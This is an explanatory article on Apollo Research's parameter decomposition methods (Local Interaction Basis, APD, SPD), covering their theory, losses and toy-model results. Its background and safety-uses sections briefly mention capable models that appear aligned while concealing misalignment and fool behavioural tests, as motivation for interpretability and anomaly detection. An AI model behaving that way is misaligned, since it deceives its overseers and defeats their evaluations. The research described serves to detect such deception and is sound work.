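# Apollo Research's parameter decomposition, from the Local Interaction Basis to a decomposed language model

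## The problem and the first attempt, the Local Interaction Basis (2024)

Parameter decomposition is a family of methods for splitting a trained neural network into the separate mechanisms it computes with. A mechanism is a part of the network's learned algorithm that matters on some inputs and not on others. The methods belong to mechanistic interpretability, the study of the algorithms inside neural networks. One group of researchers developed them between 2024 and 2026, first at Apollo Research in London and later mostly at Goodfire, an interpretability company. The group's first method, the Local Interaction Basis (LIB), did not split the parameters and failed on language models, but the group used the theory behind it in later methods.

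A network's parameters, or weights, stay fixed once training ends. Its activations are the values that each layer computes, and they change with the input. A typical layer multiplies the previous layer's activations by a matrix of weights and applies a simple nonlinear function to each result. A common choice is the ReLU, which leaves positive numbers unchanged and turns negative ones into zero. Each position in the layer's output is called a neuron.

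Single neurons rarely have one meaning, especially in language models. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) gives the example of a neuron that responds to city names, date formats, programming-language tokens and proper names. The usual explanation is superposition, in which a layer represents more features (properties of the input) than it has dimensions by letting their directions overlap. The overlap causes interference, but most of the possible interference never occurs if only a few features are active at a time. *Toy Models of Superposition* (2022) demonstrated superposition in very small networks, including one with five features to store in two dimensions.

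A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a tool for undoing superposition. It rewrites a layer's activations as a sum of a few directions from a large learned dictionary. A transcoder is a related tool that predicts a layer's output from its input, using many units of which few are active at once. *Transcoders Find Interpretable LLM Feature Circuits* (2024) argues for transcoders on the grounds that an SAE reconstructs activations but gives no general account of how a layer turns inputs into outputs.

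Both tools depend on a dictionary whose size the researcher picks, and larger dictionaries tend to split one feature into narrower ones, which is called feature splitting. *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis* (2025) cites a feature for base64, a way of writing data as text, which became three features in a larger SAE: one for letters, one for digits and one for encoded ASCII. It is therefore unclear which dictionary, if any, contains the network's own units. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (2026) points out that the SAE training objective can favour a split where the underlying features have no finer structure, so some of the splitting may come from the tool.

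### What Apollo Research wanted from interpretability

Apollo Research started in May 2023 as an organisation that tests AI systems for deception. Apollo Research (2023) used "deception" to mean that a model appears aligned with its overseers' aims but conceals that it is not. According to the longer launch post on the forum LessWrong, *Announcing Apollo Research*, the founders expected sufficiently capable models to fool every behavioural test, so evaluators would eventually need interpretability to look inside them. They also thought that interpretability was not yet good enough to use on the strongest models of the day.

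Apollo therefore ran a research programme on interpretability, with two projects. One continued work on superposition. Lee Sharkey, a co-founder, had worked on SAEs at the company Conjecture, according to the profile *Lee Sharkey* by the training programme MATS. The other project was a new approach that the launch post did not name, very probably the one Apollo published a year later in two papers. *Using Degeneracy in the Loss Landscape for Mechanistic Interpretability* (Bushnaq, Mendel and colleagues, 2024) sets out the theory. *The Local Interaction Basis* (Bushnaq, Heimersheim and colleagues, 2024) builds a method on that theory and tests the method on four kinds of network. Lucius Bushnaq had worked on both the theory and the method before anyone else joined.

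### Many weight settings, one function

The theory starts from the fact that many different settings of the weights compute the same function. For example, doubling every weight leading into a ReLU neuron and halving every weight leading out leaves the network's output unchanged. Attention heads, the parts of a language model that move information between positions in the text, have a similar freedom. Two of a head's matrices, W_O and W_V, affect the output only through their product, so any other pair with the same product gives the same output. Bushnaq and colleagues call this freedom degeneracy. Because of it, someone who reads the weights or activations directly sees arbitrary choices mixed in with the actual computation. A good description of the network should be the same for every equivalent setting of the weights.

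To count how much freedom a network has, the theory paper borrows from singular learning theory, a branch of statistics due to Sumio Watanabe. Picture parameter space, in which all of a network's weights, listed in order, form a single vector. Around the trained network lies a region where the loss (the error that training reduces) stays below some small threshold ε. Call the volume of that region V(ε). As ε shrinks, the volume shrinks roughly like ε to the power λ, and λ is the learning coefficient. For one weight w with loss w², the region runs from −√ε to +√ε, so λ is ½. A weight with no effect on the loss adds nothing to λ. In the simplest case, where N_free of the N weights can vary at no cost and the rest enter the loss quadratically,

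λ = ½ (N − N_free),

so that twice λ counts the weights that do something.

Interpretability needs two changes to this definition. Bushnaq and colleagues replace the training loss with a "behavioural loss", the mean squared difference between the outputs of the altered network and the original, because two networks can have the same average loss while computing different functions. Watanabe's theory takes ε to zero, but they keep it finite so that two functions that differ only by noise count as the same. Twice the resulting λ is the effective parameter count. They conjecture that a description free of all degeneracy would need exactly that many parameters. They leave the choice of ε as an open problem.

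The paper identifies three structures inside a network that create degeneracy, and does not present them as a complete list.

- The activations in a layer may be linearly dependent, meaning that some combination of them is zero on every input. Each such dependence frees as many weights as the next layer has neurons.
- The gradients passed back to a layer may be linearly dependent. There are then directions in which the layer's values could change without changing the final output, at least to a first approximation.
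- Several ReLU neurons may switch on and off on exactly the same inputs. Between them they then act as one linear map, and one can mix their weights without any effect.

Degeneracy also gives a reason to expect networks to contain modules. If two parts of a network do not interact, their freedom to change parameters without changing the loss adds up. Interaction can reduce this freedom. With the loss w₁²w₂², either weight can move away from zero alone, but not both together, so the zero-loss set is a one-dimensional cross instead of a two-dimensional plane. Singular learning theory predicts that training favours degenerate solutions, so modular solutions should have an advantage, other things being equal. This argument is heuristic. It holds the connections between modules fixed and does not account for the freedom that comes from varying them, and the paper acknowledges that most low-loss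 solutions might not be modular.

The practical proposal was the interaction basis, a change of coordinates that removes the degeneracy due to dependent activations and dependent gradients, but not the degeneracy due to synchronised neurons. Its derivation assumes that activations and gradients are statistically independent and that each free direction lies mostly within one layer, which Bushnaq and colleagues call strong assumptions. They proved that in a network without nonlinearities, each feature in the new coordinates affects exactly one feature in the next layer, but they had no such proof for ordinary networks.

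### How LIB works

LIB is a version of the interaction basis that takes only the next layer into account. It gives each layer's activations a new set of axes. The weight matrices can be rewritten to match, but they are not split into parts. LIB is the forerunner of the weight-splitting methods, which grew out of the same theory and involved many of the same people.

LIB also assumes that a layer has no more features than dimensions. Bushnaq and colleagues thought neurons could have mixed meanings either because features are in superposition, or because there are few enough features to fit but they do not line up with the neurons. They chose to test the second explanation. Their summary on the AI Alignment Forum, also titled *The Local Interaction Basis*, explains that they wanted to start from the simplest version of the theory and to try an approach that did not depend on the same assumptions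 as everyone else's research.

The procedure begins with principal component analysis (PCA), which finds the directions along which data varies most. For each layer, the researchers collect the activations over a dataset, subtract the mean and rotate the axes onto the principal components. They drop directions with almost no variance and rescale the others so that each has a variance of one. They can then rotate the axes again later, and the variance along each axis will still be one.

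The second rotation uses the Jacobian, a table of derivatives that records how much each feature in the next layer would change if one nudged each direction in the current layer. The researchers compute a Jacobian for every data point, stack them all into one tall matrix and apply singular value decomposition (SVD). This factorisation finds the input directions that a matrix stretches most, along with a stretching factor for each, its singular value. The layer's axes are then turned to line up with those directions. A direction with a singular value near zero has no effect on the next layer, however much it varies, and the researchers drop it. They multiply each surviving direction by its singular value, so that its size reflects its importance downstream. Written out, the new activations are

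f̂ = Λ^½ V D^(−½) U (f − mean),

where U and V are the two rotations, D holds the variances and Λ the squared singular values, averaged over the dataset.

Each Jacobian uses the LIB features of the following layer, so the computation starts at the final layer and works back towards the input. The final layer gets only the centring and the PCA rotation. The second rotation is meant to make interactions sparse, so that each feature depends on few others. The SVD directions always give the sparsest possible interactions for a single data point, but using them for a whole dataset is, in the paper's word, a guess. The team also tried the older version, which takes derivatives all the way to the output, and found that it gave similar results but required more computation.

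The researchers then draw the network as a graph whose nodes are the features along the new axes. They compute the edges with integrated gradients, a standard way of attributing an effect to its causes. This method scales a layer's activations up from zero to their actual values, averages along the way the derivative of a next-layer feature with respect to the earlier feature, and multiplies the average by the earlier feature's activation. The edge strength is the root mean square of the result over the dataset, because positive and negative influences would cancel in a plain average. To measure sparsity, the researchers delete edges, starting with the weakest, and count how many they can remove before performance drops past a set limit.

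Finally, the Leiden algorithm, a standard tool for finding communities in graphs, groups the features into modules. It works on the logarithms of the edge strengths, because the degeneracy theory suggests that separate connections between two modules add up logarithmically.

### Results on two small networks

In every experiment, the team compared LIB with PCA alone to measure what the second rotation adds. The first test was a one-layer transformer that adds two numbers between 0 and 112 and gives the remainder after division by 113. Earlier research had shown that such networks compute with sines and cosines of a few frequencies, so the features could be checked against a known answer. The team trained five copies from different random seeds, and all five reached perfect accuracy.

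LIB did best at leaving out features that the network does not use. Bushnaq and colleagues checked the first 25 middle-layer features in each of the five networks by hand and counted those with incoming edges but no outgoing ones. They found about 14 with PCA and 3 with LIB. The count is rough, and six of the PCA features came from a single network.

LIB's features were cleaner than PCA's in only one of the five networks. The team counted how many of the top ten features in each layer had a single frequency term that explained more than 90% of the variance. The two bases tied in three networks, and PCA led 16 to 14 in a fourth. LIB led 13 to 5 in the fifth, which was also the network that had the six unused PCA features.

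The edge counts were also mixed. To keep accuracy above 99.9%, LIB needed fewer edges than PCA across the attention layer for every seed, but across the MLP, the block of neurons that follows attention, for only three of the five seeds. The modules matched the frequencies well in one hand-picked network, after some tuning of the Leiden algorithm, and less well in the others.

The second test used small networks that sort images from the standard CIFAR-10 dataset into ten classes of animals and vehicles. The networks had two hidden layers of 60 neurons and were weak classifiers, with an accuracy of 46.6% to 48.4%, compared with 41% for logistic regression on the pixels. LIB gave sparser interactions than PCA in every layer for every seed. In the network that the paper examines most closely, 25 edges between each pair of layers were enough to keep accuracy within 0.1 percentage points of the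 original.

LIB also isolated one direction in each layer that separates animals from vehicles, while PCA spread this distinction over several directions. The final layer's direction alone had an AUROC of 0.932, compared with 0.946 for the whole network. AUROC is the probability that a classifier ranks a random member of one group above a random member of the other (0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect).

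The animal-or-vehicle label explained only 54% of the variance along this direction, so the rest could have been noise or a second function. The team set the value along the direction for every image to the average for that image's true group, and accuracy rose from 47.6% to 54.6%. Some gain is expected when a network is given part of the answer, but there would have been none if later layers used the direction for something else. Overwriting the values would also have disrupted any important second function, so most of the remaining variance is more likely to be noise. This is the best result in the paper, though it concerns a coarse distinction in a network that probably relies on simple cues such as hue and brightness.

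### Failure on language models

The language models were GPT2-small, with 12 layers and 85 million parameters, and TinyStories-1M, which has about a million parameters and writes simple children's stories. In GPT2-small, the first four LIB directions were easy to interpret because they track position in the text, which explains around 97% of their variance. One marks the first position, one grows steadily along the sequence, and two rise and fall in a wave. PCA found much the same directions.

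Most of the other directions made little sense. One from the middle of the model responded most strongly to the beginnings of surnames and brand names, such as "Tupperware", with many exceptions. Another responded most strongly to the word "Hawk" in the name of a graphics card, but this did not predict which words would activate it moderately. The team warns that the strongest activations can reflect oddities of the dataset more than a direction's meaning. PCA directions were about as hard to interpret, so the second rotation had not made the directions easier to interpret.

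LIB did not make the interactions clearer. In both bases, the researchers could remove 80% to 95% of the edges in GPT2-small before the loss rose by 0.1, a limit they describe as arbitrary and fairly generous. They could remove slightly more with LIB in some early attention layers and in most MLP layers, but the differences were noisy. The remaining edges were still too dense to follow by hand, and the researchers found no evidence of modules.

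On TinyStories-1M, LIB was sparser than PCA in every attention and MLP layer. That may be because the model is smaller, or because the team could compute the Jacobians on more data, about 10 million tokens (word fragments) against 512,000 for GPT2-small. They did not repeat the GPT2-small run with more data. They judged that even an improvement from 80% of edges removed to 90% would not make new kinds of interpretability work possible. The forum post calls the outcome "mostly a negative result".

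Bushnaq and colleagues speculate that LIB failed because it assumed no more features than dimensions. They had some indirect support, since SAEs allow for superposition and the team subjectively judged SAE features easier to understand than LIB features. But no experiment changed only that assumption. The failure could also be partly due to the independence assumptions in the derivation, the neglect of synchronised neurons, or the guess that SVD directions give sparse interactions over a whole dataset.

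Adding superposition to the theory is not straightforward either. A commenter on the forum post pointed out that the theory predicts fewer meaningful directions among the weights than the network nominally has, while superposition means the activations represent more features than they have dimensions. The commenter wrote that both can be true, but only if the network has a rather special and possibly fragile relationship to its data.

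In May 2024, Apollo Research (2024) also criticized how it had run the project. It had tried to build a whole framework and a technique from scratch in about nine months, which made the parts hard to check separately, and it had moved to large models before it was sure of the results on toy ones. It had also kept its interpretability work private for the first six months because it feared helping others build more capable AI, and losing outside feedback did more harm than it had expected. Apollo still considered the theory useful and was exploring ways to connect it with the sparse dictionaries of SAEs. By December, the interpretability team had spent six months on a method that splits the weights themselves, according to Apollo Research's *18-month update* (2024). The team published the method in January 2025 as Attribution-based Parameter Decomposition.

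## Attribution-based Parameter Decomposition (January 2025)

Attribution-based Parameter Decomposition (APD) splits a network's weights into parts that add up to the original weights, with only a few parts needed for any one input. Braun, Bushnaq and colleagues (2025) introduced the method in *Interpretability in Parameter Space* and tested it on small networks whose mechanisms they believed they already knew. APD recovered most of these mechanisms, but it needed a lot of tuning and required too much compute to run on language models.

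### Why the group turned to weights

In *Lee Sharkey on Attribution-based Parameter Decomposition* (Filan, 2025), Sharkey said the method combined his dissatisfaction with SAEs, which had conceptual and practical problems, with Bushnaq's search for a theoretical foundation for taking networks apart. After LIB failed, they stopped looking for better axes for the activations and tried to decompose the weights.

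Apollo's main argument was that activations are only the results of a network's mechanisms. An SAE leaves the researcher to work out how the weights connect one layer's directions to the next layer's, and nothing in its training makes these connections sparse. A larger dictionary also means more connections to describe, even if the layer does something very simple.

A companion post from Apollo Research, *Activation space interpretability may be doomed*, distinguishes "features of the activations" from "features of the model". Suppose a layer represents blue squares, red squares, blue circles and red circles, and later layers read colour and shape separately. An SAE will tend to learn four directions, one per combination, because then only one is active at a time instead of two. The activations alone do not show that the network uses colour and shape. In another example, ten ReLU neurons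 together approximate x². The next layer reads only one direction in their ten-dimensional activation space, and identifying that direction requires the next layer's weights.

Commenters on the post objected that researchers can check whether a feature matters by changing it and watching the output. One added that a layer's activations contain everything the model needs for its prediction, so they are a good place to start. The writers conceded that they had no conclusive argument, but replied that working out the features from later computations is exactly what a decomposition is supposed to do. The post's examples prove that methods confined to one layer's activations can go wrong, but they don't show how often this happens in real models.

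Attribution-based Parameter Decomposition decomposes a network's weights into vectors in parameter space, called parameter components. Braun and colleagues give the example of a network that has stored the fact that the sky is blue. The weights that store this fact may be spread across many neurons and several layers, but together they form one component. Removing it changes the output on inputs that require the fact and should make no difference on all others. This lack of effect is the degeneracy described in the earlier theory, applied to a subset of inputs instead of the whole dataset.

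### Three requirements and the argument for them

There are infinitely many ways to write a vector as a sum of other vectors, so Braun and colleagues set three requirements for a decomposition into mechanisms.

- **Faithfulness:** the components add up to the original network's weights.
- **Minimality:** as few components as possible are necessary to reproduce the network's behaviour on each input.
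- **Simplicity:** each component uses as little computational machinery as possible.

A single component containing the whole network is faithful and minimal but not simple. Minimality favours components that specialise. If half of a dataset uses one half of a three-layer network and the rest uses the other half, each input uses only three of six well-chosen components, but would use all six if they were chosen badly.

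The team derives minimality and simplicity from the minimum description length principle, by which the best description of some data is the shortest. In the simplest case, each of C components is a rank-one matrix in a single layer. The rank of a matrix is the number of independent directions it acts on, so a rank-one matrix reads from one direction and writes to one direction. One could describe what the network does on an input by listing how strongly every component affects the output, which takes Cα bits at α bits per component. If few components matter, it is shorter to list only those, with log₂C bits to identify each one and α bits for its strength. With 1,024 components, five of them active, and 10 bits per strength, the full list takes 10,240 bits and the short list takes 100.

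A component of higher rank needs α bits for each rank but still only one label. The description length for an input x is therefore

L_MDL(x) = Σ [log₂C + α × (total rank of the component)],

where the sum runs over the active components. The first term gives minimality and the second gives simplicity.

The formula also determines when two rank-one components should count as one. Merging them saves a label whenever both are active, but wastes α bits whenever only one is. It shortens the average description if

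log₂C × (share of inputs that use both) > α × (share of inputs that use exactly one).

At α = 0 all the components merge into the original network, and at very large α only rank-one components remain. Braun and colleagues treat α as a setting for how finely the method divides the network, so the principle does not determine a single correct decomposition. Filan had expected a description-length method to choose such settings by itself. Sharkey answered that one has to hold some quantities fixed, and that a curve of trade-offs may be the best one can hope for.

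The team counts components as inactive only if they can be removed partly or wholly, in any combination, without changing the output. If the network only had to work with all the inactive components fully removed, a decomposition could qualify without revealing anything about the original network. For example, someone could take a set of expert networks unrelated to the original and add one last component equal to the original weights minus all the experts. The components would sum exactly to the original weights, and a single expert would suffice for each task. The team's requirement rules this out because removing half of the last component would wreck the network.

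Checking every combination is infeasible, and APD only estimates whether the condition holds. APD also assumes that mechanisms combine by addition in parameter space. Theories of computation in superposition give some reason to expect this, but Braun and colleagues regard it as an empirical question for real networks.

### How APD works

The researchers choose a number of components and start them at random values. Each component P_c is a vector the same length as the network's full weight vector θ*, so it can have entries in every layer.

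In each training step they first run the original network and compute the gradient of each output with respect to the weights. The gradient gives a rough estimate of how much the output would change if one removed a component. The component's attribution is the root mean square of these estimates over the d outputs:

A_c(x) = √[ (1/d) Σ_o (∇f_o(x) · P_c)² ],

where f_o is output number o and ∇ is the gradient with respect to the weights.

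They then keep the k components with the largest attributions, add them up and run the input through the network again with only the summed weights. Training adjusts the kept components to make the second output match the first. In practice the team used batch top-k, which picks the largest attributions across a whole batch of inputs, so the number of active components averages k per input but can vary between inputs.

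The three losses are

L_faithfulness = Σ (θ* − Σ_c P_c)², summed over all weights,

L_minimality(x) = D( f(x, θ*), f(x, Σ_c s_c(x) P_c) ),

L_simplicity(x) = Σ_c s_c(x) Σ_l Σ_m |λ_clm|^p.

Here s_c(x) is 1 for the k components kept and 0 for the others, D measures the difference between two outputs, such as their mean squared error, and λ_clm is the m-th singular value of component c's matrix in layer l. Training minimises the first loss plus β times the second plus α times the third. The minimality loss is low when the k components kept can reproduce the original network's output without the others. It does not count components, because k already fixes their number.

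The simplicity loss uses a Schatten norm in place of rank, because gradient descent cannot minimise rank directly. The experiments set the norm's exponent p to 0.9 or 1. With p = 1, a matrix with a single singular value of 1 gives a loss of 1, while a matrix with the same Frobenius norm but two equal singular values of about 0.71 gives a loss of about 1.41. The loss therefore pushes each component towards using few directions and few layers.

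For some networks, the team also trained the second run to match some of the original's hidden activations, since different computations can lead to the same output. They kept the biases, the constants that a layer adds to its results, together as one component that is always active. They also tried penalising the attributions directly instead of fixing k, but this worked less well in early trials, and they did not know why.

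### A worked example: five features in two dimensions

The first test was the toy model of superposition. The network squeezes its input features into fewer dimensions with a matrix W and then tries to restore them with the same matrix transposed:

x̂ = ReLU(WᵀWx + b).

In an idealised version with five features and two dimensions, the five columns of W have length 1 and point in directions 72 degrees apart, and every bias is −0.31. Let feature 1 equal 1 and all other features 0. Now replace W with Z⁽¹⁾, a matrix that keeps the first column of W and has zeros everywhere else. The final outputs are the same:

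| Output | Before the ReLU, with W | Before the ReLU, with Z⁽¹⁾ | Final output, both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Feature 1 | 1 − 0.31 = 0.69 | 1 − 0.31 = 0.69 | 0.69 |
| Features 2 and 5 | 0.309 − 0.31 = −0.001 | −0.31 | 0 |
| Features 3 and 4 | −0.809 − 0.31 = −1.119 | −0.31 | 0 |

The other four columns are unnecessary on this input. The five single-column matrices also add up to W, and each has rank one, so they meet all three requirements. Braun and colleagues took them as the ground truth that APD should find. Singular value decomposition could not find them, because W has two rows, so its rank is at most two and the decomposition gives at most two parts.

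The match is imperfect when several features are active. If features 1 and 3 both equal 1, the full matrix gives 0.308 for feature 2, which is absent, and 0 for features 1 and 3. The matrices Z⁽¹⁾ and Z⁽³⁾ together give 0 for every feature. APD trains its components to reproduce the original network's output, including such errors.

The team measured how closely the learned components matched the columns of W in this network and in a larger one with 40 features and 10 dimensions. For each column, they found the component whose corresponding column pointed in the most similar direction. They then recorded the two columns' cosine similarity, which is 1 for identical directions, and the ratio of their lengths.

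| Network | Cosine similarity | Length ratio |
|---|---|---|
| 5 features, 2 dimensions | 0.998 | 0.893 |
| 40 features, 10 dimensions | 0.996 | 0.935 |

The columns point in almost exactly the right directions but are about 11% and 7% too short, which Braun and colleagues call shrinkage. They suspect that the minimality and simplicity losses conflict, and that interference makes the conflict worse because each component may learn small amounts of other mechanisms to copy the network's errors.

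These two measures do not test whether the columns ended up in separate components, because a single component equal to W would score a perfect 1 on both. The evidence for separation is the paper's plots of the individual components, which show essentially one column in each. The five-feature network was very brittle to train, and the team got it to work only by computing the attributions from the learned components instead of the original weights.

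### More functions than neurons

The second network had to compute x + ReLU(x) for each of 100 inputs using only 50 neurons, which the team called compressed computation. Each input was zero 99% of the time. A fixed random matrix spread the inputs over 1,000 dimensions, and its transpose mapped the result back to 100 outputs. The team expected one mechanism per input, each spread over several neurons that it shared with other mechanisms. They trained 130 components because some "die" during training, meaning no input activates them any more.

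For each input, APD found a component that used much the same neurons as the original network. The group's next paper corrected part of this result, concerning the matrix that leads out of the neurons. To test the components, the team removed half of them at random. The error rose only slightly if they kept the components for the active inputs, but rose greatly if they removed those too. This is better evidence than a resemblance between weights, because it directly tests whether many random combinations of inactive components can be removed.

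The separation was incomplete because some components also carried part of a second function. Removing them harmed the model's performance when the second function's input was active. The choice of k made this hard to avoid. On average, one input was active at a time, but the team set k to 1.28 so that enough components would almost always be available. The surplus encouraged APD to spread some functions over several components. Lowering k to 1 reduced the spreading, but more components then carried two complete functions.

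In a third network, the team divided the 50 neurons between two layers. APD again found components for individual functions, spanning both layers, but more of them served two functions than in the one-layer case. Restricting each component to rank one in each layer stopped components from implementing two complete functions and almost ended the spreading. The restriction works here because each function needs only one direction per matrix. It would rule out mechanisms that need several.

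The team also built a two-layer network by hand, using a separate group of ten neurons to approximate each of four wave-like functions. APD mostly separated the four functions, but it put some weights in the wrong component. The paper describes this result as cherry-picked from many runs.

Later work weakened the claim that the 50 neurons compute 100 functions. *Compressed Computation is (probably) not Computation in Superposition* traced the network's good performance to its random matrix, which mixes a little of each input into the other outputs. The advantage over a network that computes only 50 of the functions grew with this mixing and disappeared without it. APD may still have correctly described how the trained network uses its neurons, but the experiment does not show that APD can separate functions computed in superposition, because the network probably was not computing them that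 way.

Filan's broader concern was that both main toy models were more about representing inputs than computing with them. Sharkey shared this concern and explained that a network with known representations is much easier to build than one with several known steps of computation.

### A new definition of "feature"

Interpretability researchers often use the word "feature" but have struggled to define it. Braun and colleagues used their components to propose a definition, in which a network's features are the properties of the input that activate particular mechanisms. For example, a network has a cat feature if it has a mechanism that it uses on cats.

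Earlier definitions of a feature had known problems. If any function of the input can be a feature, then "cat or car" is as good a feature as "cat". If features must be interpretable, the definition excludes concepts that people do not yet understand. A third definition is that a feature is a property to which a large enough network would dedicate a neuron, but this explains one network by appeal to another.

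The new definition handles "cat or car" well. Suppose a network has a rank-one mechanism for cats and another for cars, and the two are never active together. On a picture of a cat, the separate cat component takes log₂C + α bits to describe, while a merged cat-or-car component would take log₂C + 2α, so the method should keep the two mechanisms separate. It would use one component for both cats and cars only if the network had a single mechanism for both.

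Properties that always occur together are harder to separate. Filan asked what APD would do to a car whose steering wheel and speedometer are in use on every trip. They would become one component, because merging them saves a label and has no drawback. Sharkey agreed that separating mechanisms requires data in which one is used without the other. A network's features therefore depend on the dataset and, through α, on how finely the researcher chooses to divide the network.

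Some mechanisms don't correspond to any feature. For example, a network may apply the same linear map to every input, so no particular property of the input activates it. Braun and colleagues describe components as steps in the network's algorithm, only some of which have a matching feature. They also expected this definition to avoid feature splitting, because the components must add up to the network's fixed weights.

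### Hoped-for safety uses

The team hoped that APD's successors would help with mechanistic anomaly detection, which looks for cases where a model reaches its output through unusual internal mechanisms. If each input uses only a few known components, an unfamiliar combination could be a warning. A commenter on the team's forum summary, *Attribution based parameter decomposition*, thought the method suited this purpose, and one of the researchers agreed. Braun and colleagues also mention editing models precisely and unlearning, which means removing particular knowledge or abilities. Both involve changing weights, and APD already describes mechanisms as weights.

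Sharkey gave the example of looking for mechanisms of deception in a reasoning model such as OpenAI's o3. He thought studying the weights that produce behaviour in new situations might support firmer predictions than studying activations. The paper tested none of these uses. A commenter on *Activation space interpretability may be doomed* pointed out that any approach based on weights is limited, because someone who knows exactly how a classifier separates A from B can't conclude anything about safety without also knowing what A and B are.

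### Limits of the method

Each component takes as much memory as the whole network. If the number of components grows in proportion to the number of weights N, total memory use could in the worst case grow like N². Braun and colleagues thought that low-rank components confined to fewer layers would reduce this. They also argued that SAEs might be no more efficient than APD once one trains them on every layer and works out the connections between them.

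The method's sensitivity to its settings was the more immediate obstacle. Sharkey said that the team chose k by searching for the value that gave the known correct answer, which is impossible for a language model because the correct answer is unknown. The weights given to the three losses also strongly affected the results. The team had less trouble with its larger toy networks and hoped that the problem would ease with scale, but had no evidence from realistic models.

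The attributions were another weak point because they used gradients, which measure the effect of a tiny change, to estimate the effect of removing a whole component. If an attention head puts nearly all its weight on one word, small changes to its parameters barely affect the output. The head then looks unimportant from its gradient, even though removing the relevant component could change the output a great deal. The team's list of possible replacements included integrated gradients and learned masks that determine how much of each component is present on each input.

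APD is also biased towards mechanisms in a single layer. The simplicity loss sums rank across matrices, so a mechanism spread over two layers can have a higher loss than an equivalent mechanism in one. The team had no measure of simplicity that was independent of how a network divides its work between layers.

Some networks may have no useful decomposition of this kind. Sharkey thought that a network trained on modular addition, the task on which the team had first tested LIB, might use all its mechanisms on every input. APD would then return the original network as a single component. He was willing to accept this because he expected language models to use different mechanisms on different inputs.

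The group's later work, including *Interpreting Language Model Parameters* (2026), kept the idea of sparsely used vectors that add up to the weights but changed the procedure for finding them. Bushnaq, Braun and Sharkey proposed a replacement in *Stochastic Parameter Decomposition* (June 2025), calling APD impractical because it took too much compute and was sensitive to settings.

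## Stochastic Parameter Decomposition and what it corrected (2025)

Stochastic Parameter Decomposition (SPD) has the same goal as APD but needs less memory and less tuning. Bushnaq and Braun did most of their work on it at Apollo, but they and Sharkey were at Goodfire by the time the paper appeared in June 2025. Goodfire's announcement, *Towards Scalable Parameter Decomposition*, credits Apollo with much of the foundational work. SPD succeeded on toy networks where APD had failed, and showed that one of APD's published results was wrong.

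### Three changes to the method

The first change concerns the size of the parts. Each APD component was as large as the whole network. Bushnaq and colleagues instead split every weight matrix separately into rank-one matrices, which they call subcomponents:

W ≈ Σ_c U_c V_cᵀ.

Subcomponent c reads from the direction V_c and writes to the direction U_c. A matrix with 1,000 rows and 50 columns has 50,000 entries, but each subcomponent can be stored as 1,050 numbers. A matrix can have more subcomponents than it has rows or columns, which allows for mechanisms in superposition. If a mechanism has a higher rank or spans several layers, it appears as a group of subcomponents that are active together, and the researcher adds them up afterwards. Rank-one matrices are already simple, so SPD has no simplicity loss.

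The second change replaces gradient attributions with a learned score. Ablating a subcomponent means multiplying it by a number below 1, and multiplying by 0 removes it. A subcomponent's causal importance, g, measures how far one can ablate it on a given input without changing the output. At g = 0 one can ablate it by any amount, at g = 0.95 by up to 5%, and at g = 1 not at all. Measuring g directly would take too many trials, so the team trains a tiny network for each subcomponent to predict it. This network takes a single number, the strength of the layer's incoming activations along V_c, passes it through one small hidden layer, and clips the result to between 0 and 1.

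Random masks are the third change, and they take the place of top-k selection. On each training step, SPD multiplies every subcomponent by a mask

m_c = g_c(x) + (1 − g_c(x)) r_c,

where r_c is a fresh random number between 0 and 1. A subcomponent with g = 1 always stays whole. With g = 0, its mask can land anywhere from 0 to 1. With g = 0.2 and r = 0.5, the mask is 0.6. The masked matrix is

W′ = Σ_c m_c U_c V_cᵀ,

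and training pushes the network with masked matrices to give the same output as the original. Stefan Heimersheim, one of APD's developers, suggested training on random ablations. The team had previously used them only to check finished decompositions.

SPD has four losses:

L_faithfulness = (1/N) Σ (W − Σ_c U_c V_cᵀ)², summed over all N weights,

L_recon = (1/S) Σ_s D( f(x, W′⁽ˢ⁾), f(x, W) ),

L_layerwise = (1/LS) Σ_l Σ_s D( f(x, W with only matrix l masked), f(x, W) ),

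L_minimality = Σ_l Σ_c |g_c^l(x)|^p.

Here S is the number of random draws (one was enough), L is the number of matrices, and D measures the difference between two outputs. The layerwise loss is there because masking every matrix at once gives a noisy training signal. The total is

L_SPD = L_faithfulness + β₁ L_recon + β₂ L_layerwise + β₃ L_minimality.

Without the minimality loss, the tiny networks could output g = 1 for every subcomponent, and the reconstruction would be perfect. The minimality loss pushes each g down until further ablation damages the output. Subcomponents with g = 0 are still partly present on most draws, so they keep receiving gradients that can correct a wrong score. In APD, components outside the top k did not get this correction.

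### Why every combination counts

SPD keeps APD's rule that parts count as unimportant only if any combination of them can be removed without changing the output. Suppose that on some input subcomponent A adds 3 to an output and subcomponent B subtracts 3. Removing both changes nothing, but removing A alone lowers the output by 3. If the rule only required that all the unimportant parts could be removed together, both could count as unimportant. Under the stricter rule, both are important. *Interpreting Language Model Parameters* explains this with the case of two components that cancel out.

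The weaker rule would also allow the kind of decomposition that APD's rule was meant to exclude, in which invented parts imitate the network and filler makes the weights add up. Almost every random mask leaves some of the filler in place, which spoils the output.

Bushnaq and colleagues point out that a subcomponent may be causally important even though removing it alone leaves the output intact, because a second mechanism in the network sometimes takes over when the first is missing. Causal importance therefore differs slightly from the usual idea of causal dependence, in which removing a cause changes the output.

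Training can only sample the possible combinations, so it may miss a harmful one that random draws rarely produce. The group's 2026 method therefore also searches deliberately for harmful masks.

### Accurate lengths and a test for feature splitting

On the toy model of superposition, SPD recovered the columns of the weight matrix almost exactly. The cosine similarities rounded to 1.000, and the shrinkage seen with APD nearly disappeared.

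| Network | APD length ratio | SPD length ratio |
|---|---|---|
| 5 features, 2 dimensions | 0.893 | 0.993 |
| 40 features, 10 dimensions | 0.935 | 1.010 |
| 5 features, 2 dimensions, hidden identity matrix | did not find the mechanisms | 0.992 |
| 40 features, 10 dimensions, hidden identity matrix | did not find the mechanisms | 1.031 |

The team attributes the improvement to dropping the simplicity loss, which penalised the size of each component's weights and so conflicted with the requirement that the components add up to the original weights. SPD's minimality loss penalises g, not the weights.

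The networks in the last two rows were new. They have an extra matrix I in the middle that passes on its input unchanged:

x̂ = ReLU(Wᵀ I W x + b).

This tests for feature splitting. The layer does the same thing to every input, so its best description is a single mechanism of rank two. A transcoder trained on such a layer could instead assign one unit to each of the five features, and a larger transcoder could divide them further, with each unit active more rarely. The rank-two mechanism needs two rank-one subcomponents, and the five columns of W need one each, for a total of seven. In the smaller network, SPD started with 20 subcomponents for each matrix, and all but seven in total shrank to almost nothing. In the larger network, it found the expected 40 and 10.

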